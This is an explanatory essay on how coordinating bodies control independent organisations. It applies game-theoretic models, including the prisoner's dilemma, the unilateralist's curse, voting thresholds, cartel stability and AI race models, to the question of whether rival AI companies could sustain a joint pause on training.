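# Central control over independent organisations: what keeps it stable, and whether AI developers could sustain a joint pause

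## What central control over independent organisations means

Central control over independent organisations is an arrangement in which a coordinating body decides whether its members may take an action that each could take alone. The body may be an association, a committee, a treaty organisation, an auditor or a public agency. The members keep their own managers, owners and interests. The action may be lending, producing, publishing, broadcasting or hunting. Training AI models became a candidate for such control in September 2026, when the heads of several rival AI companies said within days of each other that development needs to slow down (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

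In a hypothetical industry, five companies train AI models, and each is ready to start its next, larger training run. Whichever company starts would get a better product and take customers from the other four. Each run would also add to the chance of an accident that would hurt all five companies and a great many people who own no part of them. Starting a run is a unilateral action, meaning that one organisation can take it without the others' permission, even though it affects them.

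If each company decides for itself whether to start a training run, a harmful run can go ahead because of error or incentives. Suppose all five companies want only the common good. Their estimates of the danger will still differ, and a run will go ahead if even one company's estimate is too low. Now suppose all five estimate the danger correctly and agree that the runs do more harm than good. Each may still start one, because it keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the harm. Better information helps reduce errors but doesn't change this incentive.

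### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two of the companies, A and B, can each make a run. A run is worth 3 to the company that makes it but does 2 of damage to each company, including the one that makes it.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0, B 0 | A −2, B +1 |
| **A goes ahead** | A +1, B −2 | A −1, B −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back too and 1 by going ahead. If B goes ahead, A gets −2 by holding back and −1 by going ahead. Either way, A does better by 1 if it goes ahead, and the same is true of B. So both go ahead and get −1, although both would have got 0 by holding back. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this puzzle, now called the prisoner's dilemma, at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The result holds for a single round but can change if A and B deal with each other repeatedly.

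With all five companies, the same figures give a worse result. Five runs do 10 of damage to each company, leaving each at 3 − 10 = −7. A company that stops alone drops to −8 and raises each of its four rivals to −5, so each company still gains only 1 by going ahead.

This is a collective action problem. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, lists five conditions for one: several independent actors, choices that harm others, a higher payoff from defecting whatever the others do, a worse result for everyone if all defect, and some obstacle to enforcement. A coordinating body that can penalise defection removes the last condition, and with it the advantage of defecting. In the table, any penalty above 1 that is certain to be applied makes holding back the better choice.

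When organisations fail to hold back, the cause is usually hard to identify. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to the dilemma, since no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives another reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that a pause made little sense then because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. If other labs thought the same, they declined because they saw little benefit in a pause, and the episode is weak evidence for the dilemma.

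### Frontier developers, and why one company's pause may only change who leads

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. Because that level keeps rising, a company that stops improving its models drops out of the group, and a newcomer with enough chips and researchers can join it. A pause is a temporary stop to specified training, research or deployment. For example, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a possible pause between the United States and China in which both sides stop advancing capabilities but continue safety research.

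Pacing means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. Amodei asks for pacing, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Pacing and a pause can overlap, however. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. Such a rule would be a pause for a company already at that level.

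Any frontier developer could stop tomorrow. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) acknowledges this but doubts that a lone pause would achieve much, because it "would change who the front-runner is". *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), shows why with a model in which the risk of disaster depends on how capable the leading of two firms is relative to the state of safety research. If the leader is three months ahead and stops, the frontier stands still for about three months, until the rival catches up, and then advances under a new leader. If the firm in second place stops, the frontier does not slow at all.

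According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The article also reports that Anthropic put off its next large training run by at least six weeks in November 2026, which is half of a three-month lead.

Going first still has some merit, because a company can do it without waiting for a treaty. Amodei also argues that good practice spreads because recruits and customers reward it. He may well be right about safety techniques, which a rival can copy without falling behind, but a rival that copied a halt would give up the lead it had just gained.

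### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the common diagnosis in its title. That diagnosis depends on the table's payoff for a company that makes the only run. Suppose the danger is great enough to lower that payoff from +1 to −1, with the other figures unchanged. If B holds back, A then does best to hold back too (0 against −1). If B goes, A still does best to go (−1 against −2). Both companies holding back and both going are therefore stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. A coordinating body then has much less to do, because it must assure each member that the rest are holding back but need not add incentives to hold back.

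Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find both games in one model of two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary how bad the catastrophe is compared with the value of winning safely. When the states are evenly matched and the loss seems small, racing is the only stable outcome. A larger loss creates a trust dilemma, and a still larger one leads both states to pause without any agreement. In some cases where one state is ahead, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it models governments rather than AI developers. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium at present.

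Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar pattern for firms. At low risk only racing is an equilibrium, at middling risk both racing and pacing are, and at high risk only pacing survives. Part of the reasoning fits in a few lines. Let profits grow at a rate *m* when both firms advance at full speed, and let safety research advance at a fraction *g* of that speed. Two firms that keep level with safety research run no risk of disaster, and their profits grow at *gm*. Two firms that race from the same starting point see profits grow at *m* but face a yearly chance λ of losing everything (λ is a constant rate standing in for a risk that may rise over time). Racing is then worth less than pacing whenever

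λ > (1 − *g*)*m*.

If racing would raise profits by 20% a year and safety research moves at half of full speed, two firms that count only their own profits would jointly prefer to race whenever the risk is below 10% a year, which is a very high figure. They would then have no dilemma for a coordinating body to solve, and a body that served only its members would let them race, whatever the public stood to lose. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint becomes easier to support if firms also count losses to society.

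The companies' public statements do not settle whether they are in a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. In one essay, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, which is how a player in a trust dilemma would choose. In the same essay, it calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", which suggests a prisoner's dilemma. Both can be true if a company gains from going ahead only as long as the others fail to notice.

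### Forms and sources of control

Central control is a coordinating body's authority to forbid, limit, delay or order actions that members could take alone. It takes four forms.

- **Veto.** A member may not begin without consent. Amodei's proposal of November 2026, to block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety has kept up, would be a veto.
- **Quota.** A member may act up to a ceiling, for instance a yearly limit on the computing power it spends on training.
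- **Suspension.** A member must stop something it is already doing. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and its developer and the others then stop similar work until they meet set safety thresholds.
- **Order.** A member must do something, such as admit an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with roughly an employee's access.

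Whether the coordinating body holds a veto or a power to suspend matters most when it is slow or divided. If it cannot reach a decision, a member subject to a veto must wait for approval, while a member subject only to suspension can continue operating.

A central body's authority over independent organisations usually comes from one of three sources. Members can delegate it by charter or contract. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a version of the Alaga and Schuett scheme in which labs sign a contract to commission a third party's tests, notify each other of failures and pause certain work. The body can instead control something members need, such as advanced chips, and refuse it to those who disobey. Or a law can compel members to comply. But members can take back delegated authority, a body that controls a resource loses its leverage once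 a substitute appears, and a law binds unwilling companies only within the state's reach.

AI companies have disagreed about where central control should come from as much as about whether it is needed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic wanted to help build the systems for a credible slowdown, while OpenAI held that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

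Some arrangements only look like central control. If a central body can only give advice, each member still makes its own decision and risks only embarrassment by ignoring the advice. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in 2026 is close to this kind of arrangement. Its first milestones, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), include an external auditor for each company by the end of December and a compliance review by a committee of the company's own board, neither of which gives a common body the power to stop a training run.

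A merger goes too far to count as central control over independent organisations, because it ends their independence. A single owner of A and B would add up the numbers in each cell of the first table. The total is 0 for holding back, −1 for one training run and −2 for two, so the owner would hold back without any outside authority. Hierarchy within one firm is similar. When Anthropic's management delays a training run, it is deciding about its own staff and money, and it can replace a manager who refuses. A coordinating body can rarely replace its members' managers. The members still own the computers and employ the researchers, so they can disobey at any time.

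### What "sustained" means

Control is sustained if members comply even when they would gain by not complying, and if the arrangement survives a crisis, a change of leaders and the arrival of a new competitor. Observers learn most from cases where a member knows it could gain by breaking a rule and still complies. They learn little when the member would not have gained anyway. For example, a company that lacks the chips for a larger training run gives nothing up by obeying a ban on larger runs.

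How long a body has lasted is a poor substitute for this test, because a body that requires nothing of its members gives them no reason to leave and can last indefinitely. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) warn in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that an institution which survives but stays ineffective may block better efforts. Such institutions come about, they argue, when strict rules would keep important parties out and negotiators soften the rules to bring them in. Their example is the 2015 Paris climate agreement, whose drafters cut back its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, which it did, though it later left.

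Central control can also succeed when it is brief. A pause is temporary by definition, and it would succeed if it held for six months despite the expense to its members and ended on the terms they had agreed. A pause that lasted for years would still have failed if it lapsed because one member had quietly resumed training.

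## Why one joint decision can beat many separate ones

A joint decision can beat separate ones even when every member is honest, wants the same thing and has nothing to gain by defecting. This is because, when companies decide separately, one company's mistaken estimate is enough to start a harmful training run. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

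### How the curse works

In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought in rabbits, and only one of them had to misjudge the danger for this damage to happen.

Bostrom and colleagues model such cases as follows. An act has a true value *V* for everyone, which is negative if the act is harmful. Each of *N* members sees *V* plus a random error and acts if the sum is above zero. The errors are independent and average out at zero, so no member leans towards action. Write *F*(*x*) for the chance that an error is smaller than *x*. A member correctly holds back from a harmful act with chance *F*(−*V*), and all *N* hold back with that chance multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that somebody acts is therefore

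*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the act has a true value of −1. One member deciding alone would go ahead by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member does so is 50% with four members, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. Separate decisions lead to far fewer mistakes about good acts, because only one member needs to be willing, and at least one nearly always is.

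The average of many independent estimates tends to get closer to the truth as the group grows, but the highest estimate tends to get further above it. When organisations decide separately, the one with the highest estimate determines what happens. In auctions, this problem is known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overrates the item wins it and pays too much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to AI, where the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

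Suppose each of five members has a 0.1 chance of wrongly approving a harmful act, independently of the others. If each may act alone, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. If the act needs a majority, at least three members must make the same mistake, and the chance falls to about 0.009.

### Three ways of lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which members who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the excess action expected from the curse. The paper describes three ways to do this.

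Members can deliberate, sharing their data and reasoning before anyone acts. If five members pool their estimates and decide by the average, the chance of taking the act worth −1 drops from 58% to about 1%. But talking takes time, the members may not know who else is in a position to act, and well-informed people often still disagree. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous to share, as when scientists must decide whether to publish the recipe for a deadly virus.

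A member can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if all the others have held back, in which case its estimate is probably the highest and probably too high, so it should act only if its estimate exceeds zero by some margin. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best margin when the true values of possible acts are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two members, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. Four members who follow this rule take the act worth −1 about 9% of the time instead of 50%, and they still take an act worth +1 about 94% of the time. But to set the margin, each member has to know roughly how many others there are and how accurate they are.

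The remaining way is for each member to follow the group's decision while keeping its own opinion. Almost any rule that puts one party in charge will help. Even letting the tallest member decide cuts the error from 58% to 16%, though nobody would accept such a rule. Bostrom and colleagues prefer that members follow existing laws and customs or hold a majority vote. A majority vote cuts the error to 3% in the same example. If no vote is possible, each member can choose to act only if it thinks a majority would approve. Existing law may not help across borders, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest. A group can also create a new procedure, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended research on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 could agree on guidelines.

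Of the three methods, a coordinating body relies on deference. Deference requires less judgement from members than the other two, since they don't have to agree or reason well about their own errors, but they do have to obey.

### How many votes should a proposal need?

Requiring everyone's consent creates the reverse problem, because one mistaken member can block a good act. If five members must all agree and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that the act is blocked. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, though they note that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest error.

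*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) gives the general formula. If each of *n* members approves with chance *p*, the chance that at least *k* approve is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*j*) for *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. For five members who are each wrong 10% of the time, the formula gives these results.

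| Approvals needed | Chance of approving a harmful act | Chance of blocking a good act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.08 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.08 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to approve a harmful proposal than to reject a good one. Suppose harmful and good proposals are equally common. Moving from three approvals to four changes the outcome only when exactly three members approve, and the odds are then 9 to 1 that the proposal is good. The stricter rule is therefore better only if approving a harmful proposal is more than 9 times as bad as rejecting a good one. By the same reasoning, unanimity is best only if approving a harmful proposal is more than 729 times as bad. These multiples fall if harmful proposals are more common than good ones or if members are less accurate.

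Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, reaches a stricter rule from a different starting point. His example is cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. He cites a rough cost of eight billion dollars a year, cheap enough for one country to do it alone and impose the result on all the others. His voters make no mistakes about the facts, but they want different amounts of cooling, and each loses more from a unit too much than from a unit too little. Let the relative weights be λ for too much and 1 − λ for too little. If a share *s* of voters wants a little more cooling, the increase is worthwhile when their gain, *s*(1 − λ), exceeds the others' loss, (1 − *s*)λ, which simplifies to *s* > λ. If too much is three times as bad as too little, λ is 3/4, so an increase needs more than three quarters of the votes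 and a decrease needs more than one quarter.

In the five-member example, a simple majority would still be the best rule if a harm were three times as bad as a lost benefit. Each vote in that example is evidence about a common question, and a few independent votes can add up to near certainty. Weitzman's model gives a different answer because a vote records the voter's own gain or loss, and further votes don't make the losers' loss any less likely. An AI company's vote on a training run would partly be evidence about a common question and partly reflect the company's own interests, so the argument about error alone probably sets the required majority too low. Weitzman calls his own proposal naive, and his exact result requires every voter to weigh the two errors alike.

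The result also depends on who votes. A vote limited to those able to act is simple to organise, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that it may be biased towards action, because some who thought the act unwise never built the capacity for it. A vote among frontier developers would exclude any company that had avoided frontier work because it feared the danger, along with everyone else an accident would harm.

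### When members make the same mistake

Majority voting works better than separate decisions mostly when members' errors are independent. Suppose that the five members rely on one shared source for half of all proposals, that this source is wrong 10% of the time, and that they judge the other half independently. A harmful act then has a 25% chance of getting through under separate decisions and a 5% chance under a majority vote. If they always rely on the shared source, the chance is 10% either way, so voting has no advantage.

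*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, cites a result by Krishna Ladha that majority voting can tolerate some correlation between votes. But in this example, if the voters rely on a shared source for just one proposal in ten, the majority's error rate doubles to 0.018. If all frontier developers judged a training run by the same safety test, a flaw in the test could mislead all of them at once, and five votes would be worth little more than one.

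A group decides better if its members form their opinions before they hear each other's. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* recommends that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Pressure to think alike as well as act together would destroy the independence that makes the group's verdict worth following.

### When the coordinating body is wrong

A single agency or official may make the joint decision instead of the members voting on it. If that decision-maker's judgement is as good as one member's, it has a 0.1 chance of approving a harmful act, far below the 0.41 chance that at least one of five members deciding separately would approve it. But it also has a 0.1 chance of blocking a good act, whereas five members free to act separately would almost never all pass it up.

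Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compares authority to a fortune that a country entrusts to investment managers. Dividing it among many managers of varying skill gives the same average result as entrusting it all to one, but with smaller swings, because good and bad results partly cancel. A very bad decision-maker may also push a country below the point from which it can easily recover. Coordination brings delays too, which do more harm when conditions change fast. Sah observes that most developing countries in the four decades before he wrote had highly centralised governments, and that a few, such as South Korea and Singapore, did very well while the great majority did poorly. That fits his argument, although these countries also differed in many other ways.

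The investment comparison works only if each manager can lose no more than his own share. When a harm falls on everyone, dividing authority among more decision-makers gives the same loss more chances to happen without making it smaller. Sah's argument is therefore strongest against central control of matters that mainly affect one member, and weakest where one member's error could ruin them all, though delay is a disadvantage in both cases.

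### Do organisations already correct for the curse?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse affects only agents who act on their own opinion without considering what they can infer from the others' inaction. In the five-member example, a rational member who favours the act would notice that its choice matters only if the other four have declined. If the others were acting on their opinions, there are four judgements against one and the odds are 729 to 1 that the act is harmful, so the member holds back. But if everyone holds back for this reason, nobody can infer anything from the others' inaction, and a member who favours the act once again has reason to go ahead.

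The agents can escape this circle by acting on a favourable opinion only some of the time, in this case about half. The chance that somebody takes a harmful act then falls from 0.41 to 0.23, and the chance that all of them miss a good one is 0.05. But a majority vote makes either error with a chance of only 0.009, and the essay concludes that rational agents still do far better by voting. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that when identical agents with the same aims cannot communicate, none can improve the outcome by departing from the best shared strategy. However, if that strategy involves chance, a single agent can also change its own odds of acting without making the expected result worse, so it has no positive reason to keep to the original odds.

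People often fail to make the correction even when their own money is at stake. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports bids from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman. When the design created a winner's curse, people bid 3.78 on average, although fully rational buyers would have bid about 3. In a version without the curse, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the rational 2. So they could handle the bidding, but went wrong when they had to work out what winning would imply. Companies with research staff may do better, but they also face a much harder judgement.

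Institutions may correct for the unilateralist's curse instead. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but doubts that the curse is often a problem in practice. He notes that a city could afford to start cooling the planet but would be very unlikely to do so against the world's objections, because countries have learned to settle such matters by long negotiation. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, since later tests exist to catch the dangers.

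Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where society has not yet built such safeguards. His example of a rare disaster is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, which scientists assessed with procedures meant for ordinary experiments. He places future AI in all three categories. The White House accord of 2026 does little to provide the missing safeguards, because it gives no common body the power to stop a training run. His reply means that the curse applies to considerably fewer activities, but it still applies to training frontier models.

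### The case for leaving organisations free to act alone

Separate decisions work better when good ideas are easy to reject and bad ones do limited damage. Suppose each of five investors recognises a good invention only 30% of the time and mistakes a bad one for good 5% of the time. If any one of them can fund an invention, a good one has an 83% chance of being funded and a bad one has a 23% chance. If a majority must agree, the chances fall to 16% and 0.1%. If good and bad inventions are equally common and a failure costs about as much as a success earns, the investors do far better deciding separately.

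In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) compare ways of organising an economy and judge the conditions that favour decentralised approval to be the more plausible ones. In their 1985 paper, they add that the case for hierarchy may be stronger where one organisation's decision affects the productivity of others. That exception covers a training run whose accidents would hurt everybody, but usually not an ordinary product launch, which is a reason to keep a coordinating body's powers narrow.

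History also seems to support freedom. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by acting against the prevailing view, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, writing that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have improved on the historical record. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. His case is awkward for their argument because most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. In the 2013 version they also name Galileo.

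The 2013 paper offers several replies. Successes may be easier to remember than failures. A vote that included the public might have supported Ellsberg. Past societies may also have punished dissent so heavily that the curse pushed them back towards the right amount of independent action. Or humanity may have been lucky, since many separate decisions to pursue science could amount to one large gamble that happened to turn out well. The paper acknowledges that the last two explanations lead to different advice. If it was luck, members should conform more from now on. If the curse was offsetting an excess of deference that still exists, removing only the curse could make matters worse.

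Several of the heroic cases also fall outside the model, which assumes that people share an aim and differ in their estimates of how to reach it. Tubman and the slaveholders did not share an aim. Semmelweis fits the model better, but anyone could abandon hand-washing if it failed. His case supports the freedom to try things whose failures stay small, but it is little evidence about acts that nobody can undo.

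### What the model leaves out

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants the common good. In a note to the 2013 version, they add that self-interested members can also go wrong because their interest may differ from the common good or because they may overestimate their own gain. In the same paper, they warn that a habit of deferring to the group would strengthen groups that harm outsiders, such as a cartel of mafia bosses.

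A vote can still help selfish members choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, both companies would vote for a rule that made them both hold back, but each would gain by breaking it.

Another assumption of the model is that every member obeys the vote, and the benefit of voting depends heavily on this. Suppose four of the five members accept the majority's decision while the fifth acts whenever its own estimate is favourable. The chance of a harmful act rises from 0.009 to 0.10, about what it would be if the fifth member alone decided for everyone. If the fifth member profits from the act and goes ahead whatever its estimate, the harm is certain however the other four vote.

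## When holding back pays each member over time

A member that would profit from breaking a rule may still keep it if the others would stop cooperating with it after a breach. For example, two companies that expect to face the prisoner's dilemma every few months can each hold back on the understanding that either will stop holding back if it catches the other cheating. Nobody outside the group has to enforce this, but it works only if cheating isn't too profitable, the others detect it soon enough, and the members care enough about the future.

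### The condition for restraint to enforce itself

Suppose a member earns *C* in every period while everyone complies. If it cheats, it earns a larger amount *D* in each of the *L* periods before the others can respond (the detection lag), and a smaller amount *P* in every period after cooperation collapses. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is the present value of one unit of profit in the next period, so a patient member has a *d* close to 1.

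Complying forever is worth *C*/(1 − *d*). Cheating brings in *D* for *L* periods and *P* from then on, which is worth

[*D*(1 − *d*^*L*) + *P* *d*^*L*] / (1 − *d*).

Complying is at least as good as cheating when *C* ≥ *D* − *d*^*L*(*D* − *P*), which rearranges to

*d*^*L* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*).

The top of the fraction is the gain from cheating in each period before the others respond, and the bottom is the drop in the cheater's earnings once they do.

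With *C* = 10, *D* = 25 and *P* = 4, the fraction is 15/21, or about 0.714. The member complies if its discount factor is at least 0.71 with a lag of one period, 0.85 with a lag of two, and 0.92 with a lag of four. A member with a discount factor of 0.8 would therefore keep a rule if the others noticed a breach after one period, but break it if they took two.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) states the same condition for cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit competition among themselves. It gives the discount factor as *e*^(−*rτ*), where *r* is the interest rate and *τ* is the time between periods. The total length of the detection lag therefore matters, but the number of periods it is divided into does not. In the example, restraint holds as long as the lag in years multiplied by *r* is below about 0.34. At an interest rate of 10% a year, this means restraint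 holds if the others notice a breach within about 3.4 years.

### When the relationship might end

Few companies can count on facing the same rivals forever. If the relationship has a 10% chance of ending after each period, a member with a discount factor of 0.95 acts as if its discount factor were 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. With a lag of two periods, complying is worth 69.0 and cheating 66.5, so the member complies. With a lag of three, cheating is worth 81.9, so it cheats. Without the risk of an ending, the same member would have complied with a lag of up to six periods.

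With a lag of two periods, even a small rise in the earnings from cheating would lead the member to cheat. They would only have to rise from 25 to just over 26.3 a period, whereas with a lag of one period they could rise to 45 before the member cheated. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, describe a model by Rotemberg and Saloner in which high demand during booms makes cheating more profitable, so the cartel has to lower its price to keep its members loyal. An AI pause could face the same problem if a new training method suddenly made the next run much more valuable. Members might then have to relax the pause or detect breaches faster.

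AI developers may also expect their contest to end soon. Suppose it has a constant chance of ending and they expect it to last another year on average. Then *r* is in effect 1 even if they ignore interest, and restraint holds in the example only if the others respond within about four months.

### A known last period and a decisive lead

Cooperation can fail long before the relationship ends if everyone knows when it will end. In the last period, a member has no future cooperation to lose, so it cheats. The others expect this, so a member gains nothing by behaving well in the period before, and it cheats then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first. A detection lag of *L* periods makes this worse, because the others cannot respond to a breach in the last *L* periods before the relationship ends.

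A pause with a fixed end date does not have to unravel in this way. Its members may keep dealing with each other afterwards, and so have other cooperation to lose. They may also be in a trust dilemma, where holding back can be stable even in a single round. An uncertain end date also helps, as long as the pause is unlikely to end in any one period.

A prize that settles the contest has the same effect as a last period, because the losers can no longer punish the winner. Suppose a cheater has a chance *q* of gaining a decisive lead before the others respond, and that it then goes on earning *D*. Its expected earnings after detection are *qD* + (1 − *q*)*P* instead of *P*, and the condition for restraint becomes

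*d*^*L* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/[(1 − *q*)(*D* − *P*)].

In the example, if *q* is above 2/7, or about 29%, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and no amount of patience can sustain restraint. For the member with an effective discount factor of 0.855 and a lag of two periods, even a 3% chance of a decisive lead is enough to make it cheat. Companies act on the chance they believe they have, so a false belief that the next training run will settle the contest can break a pause as easily as a true one.

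Belief in the danger, by contrast, makes members more willing to comply. If they expect the collapse of a pause to start a race that could ruin them, *P* is much lower. With *P* = −20 and no chance of a decisive lead, the fraction falls to 15/45, and the same member would comply even if the lag were as long as seven periods.

Dasdan is too strict in arguing that repetition cannot rescue cooperation among AI developers because it requires patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions. These conditions are a matter of degree. Cooperation can last without endless repetition if the players don't know when the game will end. The 2006 survey by Levenstein and Suslow also covers models in which firms cooperate without seeing each other's output, though noisy signals occasionally set off price wars. Dasdan also cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went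 from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. But those two states were already fighting and had no agreement on drones, so the case is weak evidence of how long an agreement lasts once rivals have made one.

### Which members defect first

Each member has its own *C*, *D*, *P* and *d*, and restraint breaks down as soon as the condition fails for one member whose defection the others cannot ignore. For example, suppose two members both have an effective discount factor of 0.855, and both would earn 25 by cheating and 4 after a collapse. A member that earns 14 by complying will comply with a lag of up to four periods, while one that earns only 6 will cheat even if the lag is one period.

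A pause would tend to divide AI developers in this way. The leader would earn more by complying because the pause would preserve its position, while a company further behind would give up its chance to catch up.

When members share a fixed gain, each also needs more patience as the group grows. In the standard model of price-fixing, *n* equal firms split the monopoly profit, a cheater takes all of it for one period, and competition then reduces profits to zero. The condition becomes *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, so *d* must be at least 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five.

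Impatience often comes from financial trouble. A company with heavy debts needs cash now to pay its lenders. If it may soon go out of business, the other members can hardly deter it by threatening lower profits later. Levenstein and Suslow's 2010 paper also cites an argument by Fershtman and Pakes that stronger firms may stop cooperating with a failing one to drive it out of the market. An AI company that must impress investors within months to survive would be a poor partner in a pause, even if its managers feared the technology.

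### Races that happen only once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest with no later rounds. In it, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a high *μ* means that skill counts for more than taking risks. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

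If no team knows any capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to the team. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

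Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the three figures for five teams to 20%, 44% and 45%. Teams take the fewest risks when they know nobody's capability, not even their own. More teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when each team knows only its own capability, because then only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 1.3% for five teams and 3% for two.

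In the model, information is dangerous when it shows how capable the others are, because a leader that sees a close rival behind it cuts corners to stay ahead. A pause needs monitoring of compliance, because restraint in a repeated game depends on knowing whether the others are complying. A coordinating body could in principle confirm that each company has stopped training without revealing how good its models are.

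In their 2013 model, Armstrong and colleagues give teams no way to hold back together, although they suggest that friendlier teams might agree to do so. The 2026 models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Roussel and colleagues add that choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slower progress at the frontier also makes everyone safer, whereas in the 2013 model safety depends only on the winner's precautions.

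### How long cartels last

Cartels are the best-measured case of rivals agreeing to hold back, and their members usually cannot enforce the agreement in court. According to Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey, the average cartel lifetime ranges from 3.7 to 10 years across studies that each cover many cartels. Many cartels collapse within a year, but others last for decades. A diamond cartel led by De Beers lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

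A 2010 paper by Levenstein and Suslow covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 years and a range from 1 to 29. The paper counts a cartel as over only when its members stopped trying to collude, so the cartels may have had little effect on prices in some of those years.

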